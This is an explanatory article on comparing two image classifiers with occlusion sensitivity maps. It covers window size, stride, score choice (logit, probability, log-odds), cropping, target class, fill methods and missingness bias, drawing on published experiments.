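# Comparing two image classifiers with occlusion sensitivity maps, and what the comparison can show

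## What an occlusion map measures and what a comparison can claim

An occlusion sensitivity map, or occlusion map, shows how much an image classifier's output depends on each part of an image. To make one, a researcher covers a small square of the image, runs the classifier again and notes how far its score for a class has fallen, then moves the square and repeats until it has passed over the whole image. Researchers have used these maps since 2013, mostly to inspect one classifier at a time. They can also compare two classifiers' maps of the same image to ask whether both classifiers depend on the same parts of it. How much this comparison can show depends on what the numbers in the maps measure, and those numbers come from each classifier's scores.

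### Class scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. The list may have only two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, or many. The 2012 edition of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this literature, has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images.

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces a raw number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials for all the classes.

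probability of class j = exp(logit of j) / sum of exp(logit of k) over all classes k

A worked example in *Softmax Regression*, from the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has three classes, with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.09. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit would leave them unchanged.

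A "class score" can be either a logit or a probability, and the two can behave differently when part of an image is hidden. In the textbook's example, suppose that hiding one corner of the picture lowers the chicken logit from 2.2 to 1.0 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The probability of chicken falls from 0.69 to 0.40, and the probability of cat rises from 0.21 to 0.40 even though the cat logit has not changed. This happens because the probabilities must sum to one, so a drop in one class's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

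### The occlusion map

Write s(x) for the class score of an image x. The value of the occlusion map at position p is then

M(p) = s(x) − s(x with the window at p hidden)

The window is the square that the researcher hides at each step, and the stride is the distance it moves between steps. The fill is whatever replaces the hidden pixels. The original version used plain grey, and the choice of fill affects the map's values. When the stride is shorter than the window, the windows overlap and each pixel falls under several of them. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a window of 5 by 5 pixels one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average drop over all the windows that contain it.

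A positive value means that the class score fell when the window was hidden, so the content there supported the class. Zero means that hiding the window didn't change the score, either because the content had no influence or because the rest of the image made up for its loss. A negative value means that the score rose. If the score is a logit, the window contained evidence against the class itself, but if it is a probability, the window may only have contained evidence for another class. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes the probability case for a picture that contains both a dog and a cat, using a related technique that hides random sets of cells. Whenever the cell with the cat's features is visible, some of the probability shifts from "dog" to "cat", so the cell gets a low value on the dog map.

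Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, show both effects with a refinement of occlusion that fills each window with content sampled to fit its surroundings. On a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labels "cockatoo", the bird's face supports the label and parts of its body count against it. The class with the second-highest score was "white wolf", and they think the body was most likely evidence for the wolf. They also made maps for three kinds of elephant on one image. With logits, the three maps look much alike because similar features identify every kind. With probabilities, the maps differ, and the ears decide which kind wins. Both sets of maps are correct, but the logit maps show what supports each kind, while the probability maps show what separates it from the other two.

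Covering any part of an image may disturb the score a little, so a drop at one place means more when it exceeds the drops elsewhere. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of classifiers that read mammograms, accounts for this. It takes the drop in the score when the lesion is filled in with surrounding tissue, and subtracts the mean drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Only a result above zero counts as reliance on the lesion.

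### Object or surroundings

The idea of explaining a prediction by removing part of the input is older than its use on images. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed, for classifiers in general, estimating an input feature's relevance from the change in the prediction when that feature is unknown. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the sliding grey square in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They had trained an eight-layer convolutional network (a network that passes small learned filters across the image) on ImageNet and wanted to know whether it was finding the object in a photograph or using the scene around it, since a network could score well on boats by detecting water.

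They slid the square over three test images and recorded three things at each position: the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity of one feature map in the fifth layer. A feature map is the grid of responses that one learned filter gives across the image. They chose the feature map with the strongest response to the uncovered image. They plotted the probability itself rather than its drop, so low values on their occlusion maps mark the important places.

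The first image shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face, and the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the face. With the face covered and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The second image shows a car. The strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class score depended most on the wheel. The third image contains several objects. The strongest feature map responded to people's faces, while the score for the correct class depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once.

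The paper concludes that the network locates objects and does not just use broad scene context. That seems right for these three pictures, but they cannot show how often it holds, and the paper reports no count over a larger set. The car and the third image also show that the strongest response inside a network can be a poor guide to what its output depends on, so finding that out requires measuring the output itself.

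Occlusion differs from many other attribution maps mainly in that its values are actual changes in the model's output. An attribution map, often called a saliency map, gives each part of the input a value for its influence on the class score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. Occlusion is the simplest of these, and Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, call it the prime example of methods that treat the network as a black box. Backpropagation methods work backwards through the network. Some compute the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes very slightly, while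 Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. These methods are fast because the number of passes does not grow with the number of pixels, but Ancona and colleagues point out that their values are hard to relate to any actual change in the output. Occlusion requires a new run for every window, but it needs no access to the model's interior, so the same procedure works on two networks of quite different design. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that occlusion measures only what a patch adds when everything else in the image is present, and ignores every other combination of visible parts. They also cite a finding by Krishna and colleagues that, across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Maps used to compare two models therefore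 need to be made by the same method, or a difference between methods will be mistaken for a difference between models.

### Three claims about two models

Researchers began to compare maps from different networks soon after the method appeared. Zintgraf and colleagues compared three standard networks of the time, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, on a photograph of a hot-air balloon. AlexNet seemed to depend more on the sky, while for VGG the basket mattered far more than anything else. VGG's second choice of label was "parachute", so they presumed it had learned to distinguish balloons from parachutes by the square basket, where a parachute would have a person. In an earlier version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), a penguin's head counts for the predicted class in VGG and against it in AlexNet. Grün and colleagues applied a backpropagation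 method to two images and four networks, and saw the more accurate networks use more sharply focused features.

All of these are readings by eye of one or two pictures, and they mix different kinds of observations. One is that AlexNet's score depends on the sky, which is about a region. Another, offered as a guess, is that VGG detects the squareness of the basket, which is about what matters within the region. A comparison might be meant to support three separate claims, each stronger than the one before.

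The weakest claim is that the same regions affect both scores. For example, hiding the dog's face lowers both models' confidence in "pomeranian", but hiding the grass does not. The claim should also include the sign of the effect, because the penguin's head mattered to both networks but in opposite directions. A claim at this level does not cover what about the face matters. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) examines a question at the same level, which is whether image regions picked out by the attention maps of DINO, a vision transformer, also let ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classify the picture.

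Knowing whether models depend on the same regions could help someone choose models for an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models and is often more accurate than its members. Zeiler and Fergus got a top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is missing from the model's five best guesses) of 16.0% on validation images from their best single network and 14.7% from six networks together. Combining helps most when the members fail on different images, since averaging can't correct a mistake they all make. If two models depend on the same regions, a hand in front of the dog's face can lower both scores at once. A third model that depends on the dog's body and tail might be a better addition, even if it is a little less accurate alone.

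A stronger claim is that both models use the same feature in those regions. One region can contain many features. A patch showing a car's wheel has a round outline, a dark colour, a pattern of spokes and an edge where rubber meets road, and a classifier could respond to any of them. Two models share a feature only if changing that feature alone would change both models' scores.

This matters to anyone who replaces a working model with a new one. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity*, a short guide to the technique, gives the example of checking that a classifier of crop diseases depends on visible symptoms such as discolouration, lesions and wilting, and not on soil or irrigation equipment. Suppose that a company uses such a classifier and buys a successor with the same accuracy. Both models depend on the leaf, but the old one uses discolouration and the new one uses drooping.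 The new model may then cope better with a camera that distorts colour and worse with a plant that droops from lack of water. Growers who have learned which photographs the old model gets wrong can apply that knowledge to the new one only if the two models use the same features.

The strongest claim is that both models combine features in the same way. One model might add up the evidence from a dog's eyes and nose, so that a photograph showing only the nose would still get half the score. Another might respond only when the eyes and nose appear together, and give the same photograph a score of zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) provides a way to express this difference by expanding the effect of hiding a patch into a series. Some terms in the series are for pixels that act alone and others are for pixels that act jointly, and the occlusion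 value is the sum of all the terms. Two models that combined features in the same way would match in the separate terms as well as in the sum.

This question matters in distillation, where engineers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. A team may have spent months testing which obstructions the teacher can handle and which odd combinations of parts it misclassifies, and would like those results to hold for the student without repeating the tests. Matching outputs on ordinary photographs do not guarantee this. A student that adds up the evidence from the eyes and the nose can return the same score as a teacher that needs both parts when both are in view, and their scores differ only when one is missing.

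## Computing comparable maps for two models

Two occlusion maps of the same image can differ because the models differ, or because one map was made with a 16-pixel window and the other with a 50-pixel window. The procedure below uses the same images, windows and target classes for both models, so that the remaining differences come from the models. Identical settings are not always enough, because the same window size or kind of score can affect the two models differently.

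### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of test images from outside both models' training data. Run both models on each image and store all their outputs.
2. Choose one target class for each image before hiding anything, and use it for both models. Keep it even if hiding a window changes a model's top label.
3. Crop each image once, so that both models receive the same part of the scene.
4. Place the window in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, and run both models on the result. Record each model's score for the target class.
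5. Move the window by one stride and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.
6. For each model, subtract every recorded score from that model's score for the uncovered image.
7. Give each pixel the average of these differences over all the windows that contained it.
8. Put both maps on the same grid of cells, with positive values meaning a fall in the score.

On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 16 × 16 pixel window with a stride of 8 pixels has (224 − 16)/8 + 1 = 27 positions along each side, or 27 × 27 = 729 in all. Each model runs once per position, so two models and 500 images require 500 × 2 × 729 = 729,000 passes, plus 1,000 for the uncovered images.

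The number of passes depends mostly on the stride. With a stride of 16 the total falls to 196,000, which would take about three minutes at an assumed speed of 1,000 images a second. With a stride of 1 it rises to 43.7 million, which would take about twelve hours. Some variants need far more computation per position. Zintgraf and colleagues ran the network on ten sampled fills for every window and moved the window one pixel at a time, which took between 20 minutes (AlexNet) and 70 minutes (VGG) per image on 2017 hardware. Large images are still a problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, describes occlusion as feasible only on selected patches or representative tiles.

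In the worked example, most pixels fall under four windows, those along the edges under two and those in the corners under one. All the pixels in an 8 by 8 block share the same windows, so the averaged map has only 28 by 28 distinct cells, which form a natural grid for the comparison. Enlarging the map to 224 by 224 pixels makes it look smoother but adds no information beyond the original 729 measurements.

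Maps made with different software may not be comparable, and the mismatch can go unnoticed. Captum, a library of attribution methods, returns the change in the output and averages overlapping windows, as in steps 6 and 7. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, returns the probability with the window hidden, so low values mark the important regions. By default it uses a 16-pixel window with 25% overlap, a stride of 12 pixels, and it gives the centre of each window more weight than the edges when it combines them. Xplique, another attribution library, measures the logit, and its default window and stride are both 3 pixels. If a researcher makes one model's map in Captum and the other's in MONAI, and forgets to subtract the MONAI values from the uncovered score, two identical models would seem to depend on opposite regions.

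### Window size and stride

A window may be too small to hide enough of a feature to change the score, or so large that it covers several features at once and the drop can't be traced to one of them. Small windows also make the map noisier, according to both the pathology review and MathWorks' software tutorial *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion*. Zintgraf and colleagues expected hiding a single pixel to have no effect, but it measurably changed AlexNet's prediction. The resulting map was hard to read because it was difficult to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it.

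In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) demonstrated both failures with a 224-by-224-pixel image of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because enough of the ball always remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted region kept growing with the window until it was much larger than the ball. When a white fence nearly filled a photograph, even a 53-pixel window barely changed the probability. The right window size therefore depends on the size of the object, which varies between photographs.

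Researchers have often chosen the window size by eye. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried windows of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on the class "tiger cat" in one photograph of a cat and a dog. They preferred 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Zintgraf and colleagues sought the same compromise but chose 10 pixels, with a different network and fill. Both groups judged by how the maps looked, which does not show that the size they chose best measures a model's dependence on parts of the image.

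The occlusion window's size can sometimes be based on a natural unit in the data. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) occludes electrical signals exactly one cycle at a time, because a shorter window would leave part of a repeating disturbance in place. It also measures how much the results change with other windows and strides. Photographs have no such unit, but a set of medical scans might if most of its lesions have a similar diameter.

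Bansal and colleagues measured how much occlusion maps change when only the settings change. They tested GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to resist small pixel changes designed to mislead it. They used 1,735 random ImageNet validation images that all four networks classified correctly. For each image and network, they compared a map made with a 29-pixel window to maps made with windows of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels, always with a stride of 3. Their main measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. The mean SSIM was 0.62 for GoogLeNet, 0.65 for robust GoogLeNet, 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 0.69 for robust ResNet-50.

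Changing the width of the occlusion window by even one pixel changed the maps. Mean similarity between maps made with a 53-pixel window and those made with 52- and 54-pixel windows was 0.92 for GoogLeNet and 0.96 for ResNet-50. Maps from other attribution methods also varied. LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels, and changing only its random seed gave mean similarities of 0.59 and 0.56 for the same two networks.

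Changing the window size altered GoogLeNet's maps more than ResNet-50's, so a similarity score between the two networks could depend on the window size. In the same experiments, a setting also made different models look more alike. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. As the number of copies increased, SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary networks grew more similar to the gradient maps of their robust versions, by up to about 1.4 times, although the networks had not changed. A large occlusion window also smooths a map, so it may have the same effect, but this experiment did not test that.

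It is therefore safer to compare two models at several window sizes. Averaging the maps over those sizes makes the result depend less on any one size, but the maps need rescaling first. Larger windows tend to cause larger drops, as Bansal and colleagues saw in the maps of both ResNet-50 networks, so their maps would dominate a plain average. An average can also hide differences between the models. Two models may match at 48 pixels because both depend on a dog's head, but differ at 16 pixels because one depends on the eyes and the other on the muzzle. Reporting the similarity at each size keeps such differences visible. Using several sizes need not take many passes. Windows of 16, 32 and 48 pixels with a stride of 16 take 196 + 169 + 144 = 509 passes per image and model, fewer than the 729 of the worked example.

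A comparison that uses only one window size can be hard to interpret. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) applied the same 50-pixel window and 25-pixel stride to a standard classifier and several robust ones. The standard model's map showed sensitivity at the margins of the image. One robust model seemed to depend only on the lesion, while the maps of several others showed no coherent pattern. Without maps at other window sizes, we can't tell whether the models with incoherent maps depend on scattered regions or whether a different window would have given clearer maps.

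As long as the stride is short, it matters less than the window size. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) found that strides from 1 to 5 pixels hardly affected the maps from its occlusion method, while longer strides gave the maps jagged edges. A stride longer than the window leaves strips of the image that no window hides. A smaller problem is that some pixels fall under more windows than others if the stride does not divide the window size evenly. This happens with the default settings of XAITK's *SlidingWindow*, a tool for producing the hidden regions, which use a window of 50 pixels and a stride of 20. Averaging corrects for the different counts, but some values are still based on fewer measurements.

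The edges of the image also need a rule. If the last window does not fit, Captum cuts it short, while Selvaraju and colleagues added a border of zeros around the image to get a full-sized map. The worked example avoids the problem because its last window ends exactly at the edge.

### Probability, logit or log-odds

Suppose two models each classify an image as "dog" or "cat". The margin is the dog logit minus the cat logit, and hiding the dog's face lowers it by 3 in both models. In the first model, which is very confident, the margin falls from 8 to 5 and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9997 to 0.9933, a drop of 0.006. In the second, the margin falls from 2 to −1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.27, a drop of 0.61. If the maps show drops in probability, the value on the second model's map is almost a hundred times as large, even though the margin fell by the same amount.

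This effect is called saturation. Once a probability is close to 1, even a large change in the logits hardly moves it. Dividing each map by its highest value does not remove the effect. Suppose that hiding a second region lowers both margins by 6. The first model's probability drops by 0.119, about 19 times as much as for the face, while the second model's drops by 0.86, only 1.4 times as much. The first map would show one bright region and the second would show two, although hiding each region lowers the two models' margins equally.

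Measuring the drop as a fraction of the original probability doesn't help either. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) describes a version of occlusion that does this and then scales the map to sum to 1. For the dog's face, the fractional drops would be 0.006 and 0.69, because the confident model's probability was already close to 1.

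Saturation does not change the order of the regions, since a larger fall in the margin always means a larger fall in the probability. A rank-based similarity score therefore avoids most of the problem, but not all of it, because step 7 averages the values before ranking and very small drops may round to the same number.

Logits do not saturate, but they can all shift together without changing the probabilities. A constant shift cancels when the researcher subtracts the occluded image's score from the original's, but a shift that depends on the image does not. For example, a third model could give the same probabilities as the second on every image, but have dog and cat logits that are both 4 higher whenever grass is visible. Hiding the grass lowers its dog logit by 4, so the grass looks like strong evidence for "dog" on its logit map, even though its probabilities do not change.

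*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes this argument for gradients and concludes that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) applies it to pairs of models, arguing that two models that behave identically around an image can have very different logit-based maps, and that separate training runs may produce such pairs. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) showed that the same freedom can brighten, dim or erase regions in class activation maps, which are built from a network's internal features. These papers argue that such effects can happen, and a researcher can check whether they do in a given pair of networks by making an occlusion map of the average of all the logits. If this average falls sharply when a window is hidden, the logit maps contain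 a change that is unrelated to the target class.

The log-odds of a class avoid both problems. They compare the probability p of the class with the probability of everything else:

log-odds of class c = log( p / (1 − p) ) = logit of c − log( sum of exp(logit of k) over all other classes k )

Any amount added to every logit cancels in the second form. With two classes, the log-odds equal the margin, so the dog's face gets a value of 3 on both models' maps. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many attribution methods into one framework, mentions the log-odds as an alternative to the probability. Zintgraf and colleagues used base-2 log-odds.

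Computing the log-odds from the logits is better than computing them from stored probabilities, because a probability can round to exactly 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. To avoid extreme values, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. This correction, which the second form of the equation does not need, brings back some saturation. With ImageNet's 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, it turns log-odds of 8 into about 6.8 and log-odds of 5 into about 4.9, so a fall of 3 shrinks to 1.9.

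Like probabilities, log-odds can rise for one class just because another class's logit falls. They also depend on the scale of the logits. If two two-class models are identical except that one has logits twice as large, every value on that model's map is twice as large. The pattern of the map is more informative than its absolute values, so it makes sense to rescale both maps or use a similarity score that ignores scale.

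How a map is rescaled can also change what it means. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* shifts each map until no value is negative, then divides it by its sum, to measure how widely a network's dependence is spread across the image. This suits that purpose, but after the shift a region with no influence may have a positive value, and evidence against the class looks like weak evidence for it. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead leaves zeros at zero and preserves the sign of every other value.

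The choice of score may matter more with few classes than with many. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that, for methods based on class activation maps, the difference between explaining logits and explaining probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew. Probabilities are still risky for a confident classifier with 1,000 classes, because their drops are tiny when p is close to 1.

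### Resolution, cropping and patches

A common way to prepare a photograph for an ImageNet classifier is to resize its shorter side to 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224. This discards 23% of a square photograph. If the other model takes the whole photograph, the same position on the two maps corresponds to different parts of the scene, and that model may depend on something cropped out of the first model's input. Cropping the photograph once, before either model's own preparation, prevents both problems.

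The two models may also take inputs of different sizes. A 16-pixel window covers one fourteenth of the width of a 224-pixel image, but the same fraction of a 384-pixel image is 27.4 pixels. Rounding to a whole pixel would make the two windows cover slightly different regions, and the results for a one-pixel change suggest that this could affect the maps. Hiding the window in the shared image before resizing it for each model keeps the region the same, though resizing slightly blurs a narrow strip along the window's borders.

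A vision transformer cuts its input into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into one unit for further processing. Many use patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 patches on a 224-pixel image. In the worked example, 196 of the 729 windows cover exactly one patch, 364 cover halves of two patches, and 169 cover a quarter of each of four. Because some windows hide one whole patch and others hide parts of several, the transformer's scores may vary with the position of the window even where the picture is uniform. Most convolutional networks start with overlapping filters and have no such boundaries, so this variation could look like a difference in what the two models depend on.

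With a stride of 16 pixels and windows of 16, 32 or 48 pixels, every window covers only whole patches. Two transformers with different patch sizes are harder to match. For example, patches of 14 and 16 pixels on a 224-pixel image share only one inner boundary in each direction, at the middle. One remedy is to repeat the procedure, shifting the grid of windows by a few pixels each time, and average the results. Another is to use windows several times as wide as either patch, so that partly covered patches make up a smaller share of the hidden area.

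### Which class to explain

When both models give an image the same label, the target class is usually that label. When they disagree, explaining each model's own prediction can make them look different even if they use the same features for each class. In the MathWorks tutorial, GoogLeNet labels a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel, "miniature poodle" with a probability of only 0.23, and "Tibetan terrier" is among its top three labels. The dog's back supports "miniature poodle", while the mouth and ears support "Tibetan terrier", so one network produces two different maps for one image. If two models disagreed over this photograph and a researcher explained each model's own label, the maps could differ in the same way even if both models used the back for poodles and the mouth for terriers.

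One solution is to use only images that both models classify correctly. Bansal and colleagues did this for all four of their networks. Selvaraju and colleagues did the same when they asked people to judge from maps which of two networks was more reliable, so that differences in accuracy would not influence the answers. This rule can exclude much of the data. The weakest of the four networks in the *SAM* experiments classified only 51% of the validation images correctly, so at least 49% were excluded. The rule also excludes every image that one model classifies correctly and the other does not, where differences in what the models depend on seem most likely to matter. High similarity on the remaining images may therefore overstate how alike the models are.

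The alternative is to keep all the images and explain the correct class for both models, whatever each one predicts. A model that gets an image wrong still gives the correct class a score, and its map shows which regions support or oppose that class. When the models disagree on an image, mapping both predicted labels with both models is also worthwhile. For example, if one model predicts "miniature poodle" and the other "Tibetan terrier", the researcher can compare the two models' maps for each breed. This needs no extra passes if the researcher stores all the outputs, since each pass gives a score for every class.

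A single map of the margin between the two labels shows only which regions push each model towards one label or the other. Each value is how much hiding a region lowers the "miniature poodle" logit relative to the "Tibetan terrier" logit. As with the log-odds, adding the same amount to every logit does not change the map.

If the two models have different lists of classes, their log-odds compare the target class with different sets of alternatives. In a model that distinguishes 120 breeds of dog, the log-odds for "miniature poodle" can fall because the score for "toy poodle" rises, which cannot happen in a model without a "toy poodle" class. Computing the log-odds over only the classes that both lists contain makes the scores comparable, if the shared names mean the same thing in both.

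### Settings to fix and report

| Setting | Rule for both models | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The same random sample from outside both training sets | Number of images, exclusions and reasons |
| Target class | The same class for each image, chosen before hiding anything | The rule, and how often the top labels differ |
| Crop and resolution | One shared crop, then each model's own input size | The crop and both input sizes |
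| Window | The same fraction of the image, at several sizes | Each size, with the similarity found at that size |
| Stride | The same fraction of the image, dividing the window evenly | The stride and the number of passes |
| Patch alignment | Whole patches where possible, otherwise the same set of shifted grids | Patch sizes and shifts |
| Edges | The same treatment of windows that do not fit | Shortened windows, added border or exact fit |
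| Fill | The same replacement content | The type of fill and its values |
| Score | Log-odds computed from the logits | The formula, the base of the logarithm and any correction |
| Overlap and sign | A plain average, with positive values for a fall in the score | The software, its version and any weighting |
| Grid and scaling | The same cells and the same method of rescaling | The number of cells and the method |

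## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

Both models should get the same fill, but it may not affect them equally. A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a researcher has to put something in the window, and that adds new content to the image. A black square on a photograph, for example, can look like a screen, a doorway or a cell in a crossword.

The fall in the class score reflects both the loss of the hidden content and the network's reaction to the fill. If a grey square over the grass lowers the score for "pomeranian", the grass may have supported the class, or the network may handle photographs with grey squares badly. Most occluded images are off-distribution (unlike the network's training images), and the network's scores for them can be erratic. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines this problem in pixel flipping,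 a test that hides the pixels with the highest values on an attribution map and records how quickly the score falls. When zeros or random noise replaced the hidden pixels, both the lost information and the unfamiliar look of the image contributed to the fall.

### What each fill hides and adds

The plain grey square that Zeiler and Fergus used hides everything in the window and takes almost no computation. It also adds four straight edges, four corners and a flat surface that were not in the photograph. How much these stand out depends on the surroundings, so the square is barely visible on a grey road but has strong edges on grass.

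Many programs fill the hidden pixels with zeros, and the resulting colour depends on when they do this. Before preprocessing, zero in all three colour channels is black. Many ImageNet classifiers then subtract the average colour of the training images and divide by the standard deviation, which turns black into about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the red, green and blue channels. A zero inserted after this step is the average colour, a brownish grey with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. Other models rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so zero is a neutral grey of about 128 in each channel. A researcher who writes zeros into the preprocessed inputs of one model of each kind has therefore used two different colours. Filling the pixels in the shared image before either model's preprocessing gives both models the same colour.

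Zero is popular partly because a zero input contributes nothing in a simple model that only multiplies and adds. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that the choice is still arbitrary when only part of the image is zero, or when the network adds constants to its sums. In medical images, a constant fill can even look like disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the gullet, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Filling part of such a recording with zeros could add evidence of disease.

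A mean fill can use the mean colour of the whole data set, the image or the window. The data set's mean is constant and behaves like grey. The image's mean usually stands out less but varies from image to image. The window's mean has the weakest edges and hides the least, because the region keeps its overall colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested this by covering a growing number of an image's segments with eight kinds of colouring and measuring the change in the probability of the top class. Filling each segment with its own mean colour hid less from the network than any single colour did, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller and more uniform. With small windows, this fill turns the image into a mosaic that may still be easy to classify.

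Blur hides texture and fine detail without creating hard edges, and it needs only one blurred copy of each image, but it leaves colours and large shapes in place. Jain and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels to entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly tell the class by eye. A low value on a blur map may therefore mean only that the remaining colour was enough for the model. If one model recognises a lemon by its yellow colour and another by its pitted skin, blurring the lemon lowers only the second model's score, although both models depend on the same region.

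Random noise hides the content completely but adds a fine speckle that few photographs contain. The map also depends on which random values are used. Averaging over ten sets of values reduces this variation but takes ten times as many passes. Both models need the same ten sets, or the noise will add differences between their maps.

Researchers can fill the window with generated content so that the image still looks natural. The simplest method extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a basic inpainting algorithm to do this in its pixel-flipping tests, to avoid visual artefacts. Zintgraf and colleagues sampled content to fit each window's surroundings, and a large generative model can draw a whole new object. A natural-looking fill may bring back the evidence the researcher meant to remove. If the window covers a dog's face and the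 body is still visible, the generator may well draw another dog's face, and the score will hardly fall. The map then shows how much that particular face mattered beyond what the rest of the picture implies.

Generation is also slow. The example in the previous section, with 500 images and 729 windows per image, needs 364,500 fills, which would take about 101 hours at an assumed one second each. The researcher has to make them only once, because both models can use the same filled images.

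A vision transformer can process an image with the hidden patches removed entirely. A standard one first turns each patch into a token, which also encodes the patch's position. The later layers don't require a fixed number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues delete the tokens of the hidden patches after this first step. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. This hides everything in the deleted patches without adding any colour, edge or texture, and each pass takes slightly less computation.

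Dropping tokens requires access to the inside of the model, and convolutional networks have no equivalent operation. Some transformers, such as Swin, need a complete grid because they merge neighbouring patches. Jain and colleagues drop the whole token when a window covers only part of its patch, so a misaligned window removes too much of the image. In the worked example, a 16-pixel window that covers a quarter of each of four patches would remove all four, which is four times the intended area.

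### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for changes in a prediction caused by the fill rather than by the loss of the hidden content. To measure it, they trained two networks of similar size on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and a small vision transformer, ViT-S (22 million). The only data augmentation was random cropping and mirroring of the training images. On 10,000 validation images, they then removed 16 × 16 pixel patches one after another, painting them black for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. They used three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. They ranked the patches with a ResNet-50's saliency map and used the same orders for both networks.

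One test image shows a flatworm. Whichever patches were missing, the ResNet gave it a wrong label, such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The transformer labeled it "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". Across the data set, when a random half of each image was painted black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread over the classes roughly as before. The ResNet's labels changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by their distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

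Because this comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with patches painted black. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet on all three measures (spread of predictions, changed labels and relatedness of the new labels), but more than it did with dropped tokens. So the advantage came partly from the network and partly from the method of removal.

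For the ResNet, filling the patches with the data set's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias without removing it, but it also hid less of the image. The bias appeared with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide and was weaker with very large ones. It also appeared in a ResNet-18, an InceptionV3, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes.

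Jain and colleagues also tested the networks on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which models label every object present. They hid the people in 21,634 photographs and compared the labels for the remaining objects before and after. The ResNet's labels changed more than the transformer's. Some of that change may reflect real use of context, since a person in a photograph makes a tennis racket more likely, but the difference between the networks fits the pattern on ImageNet.

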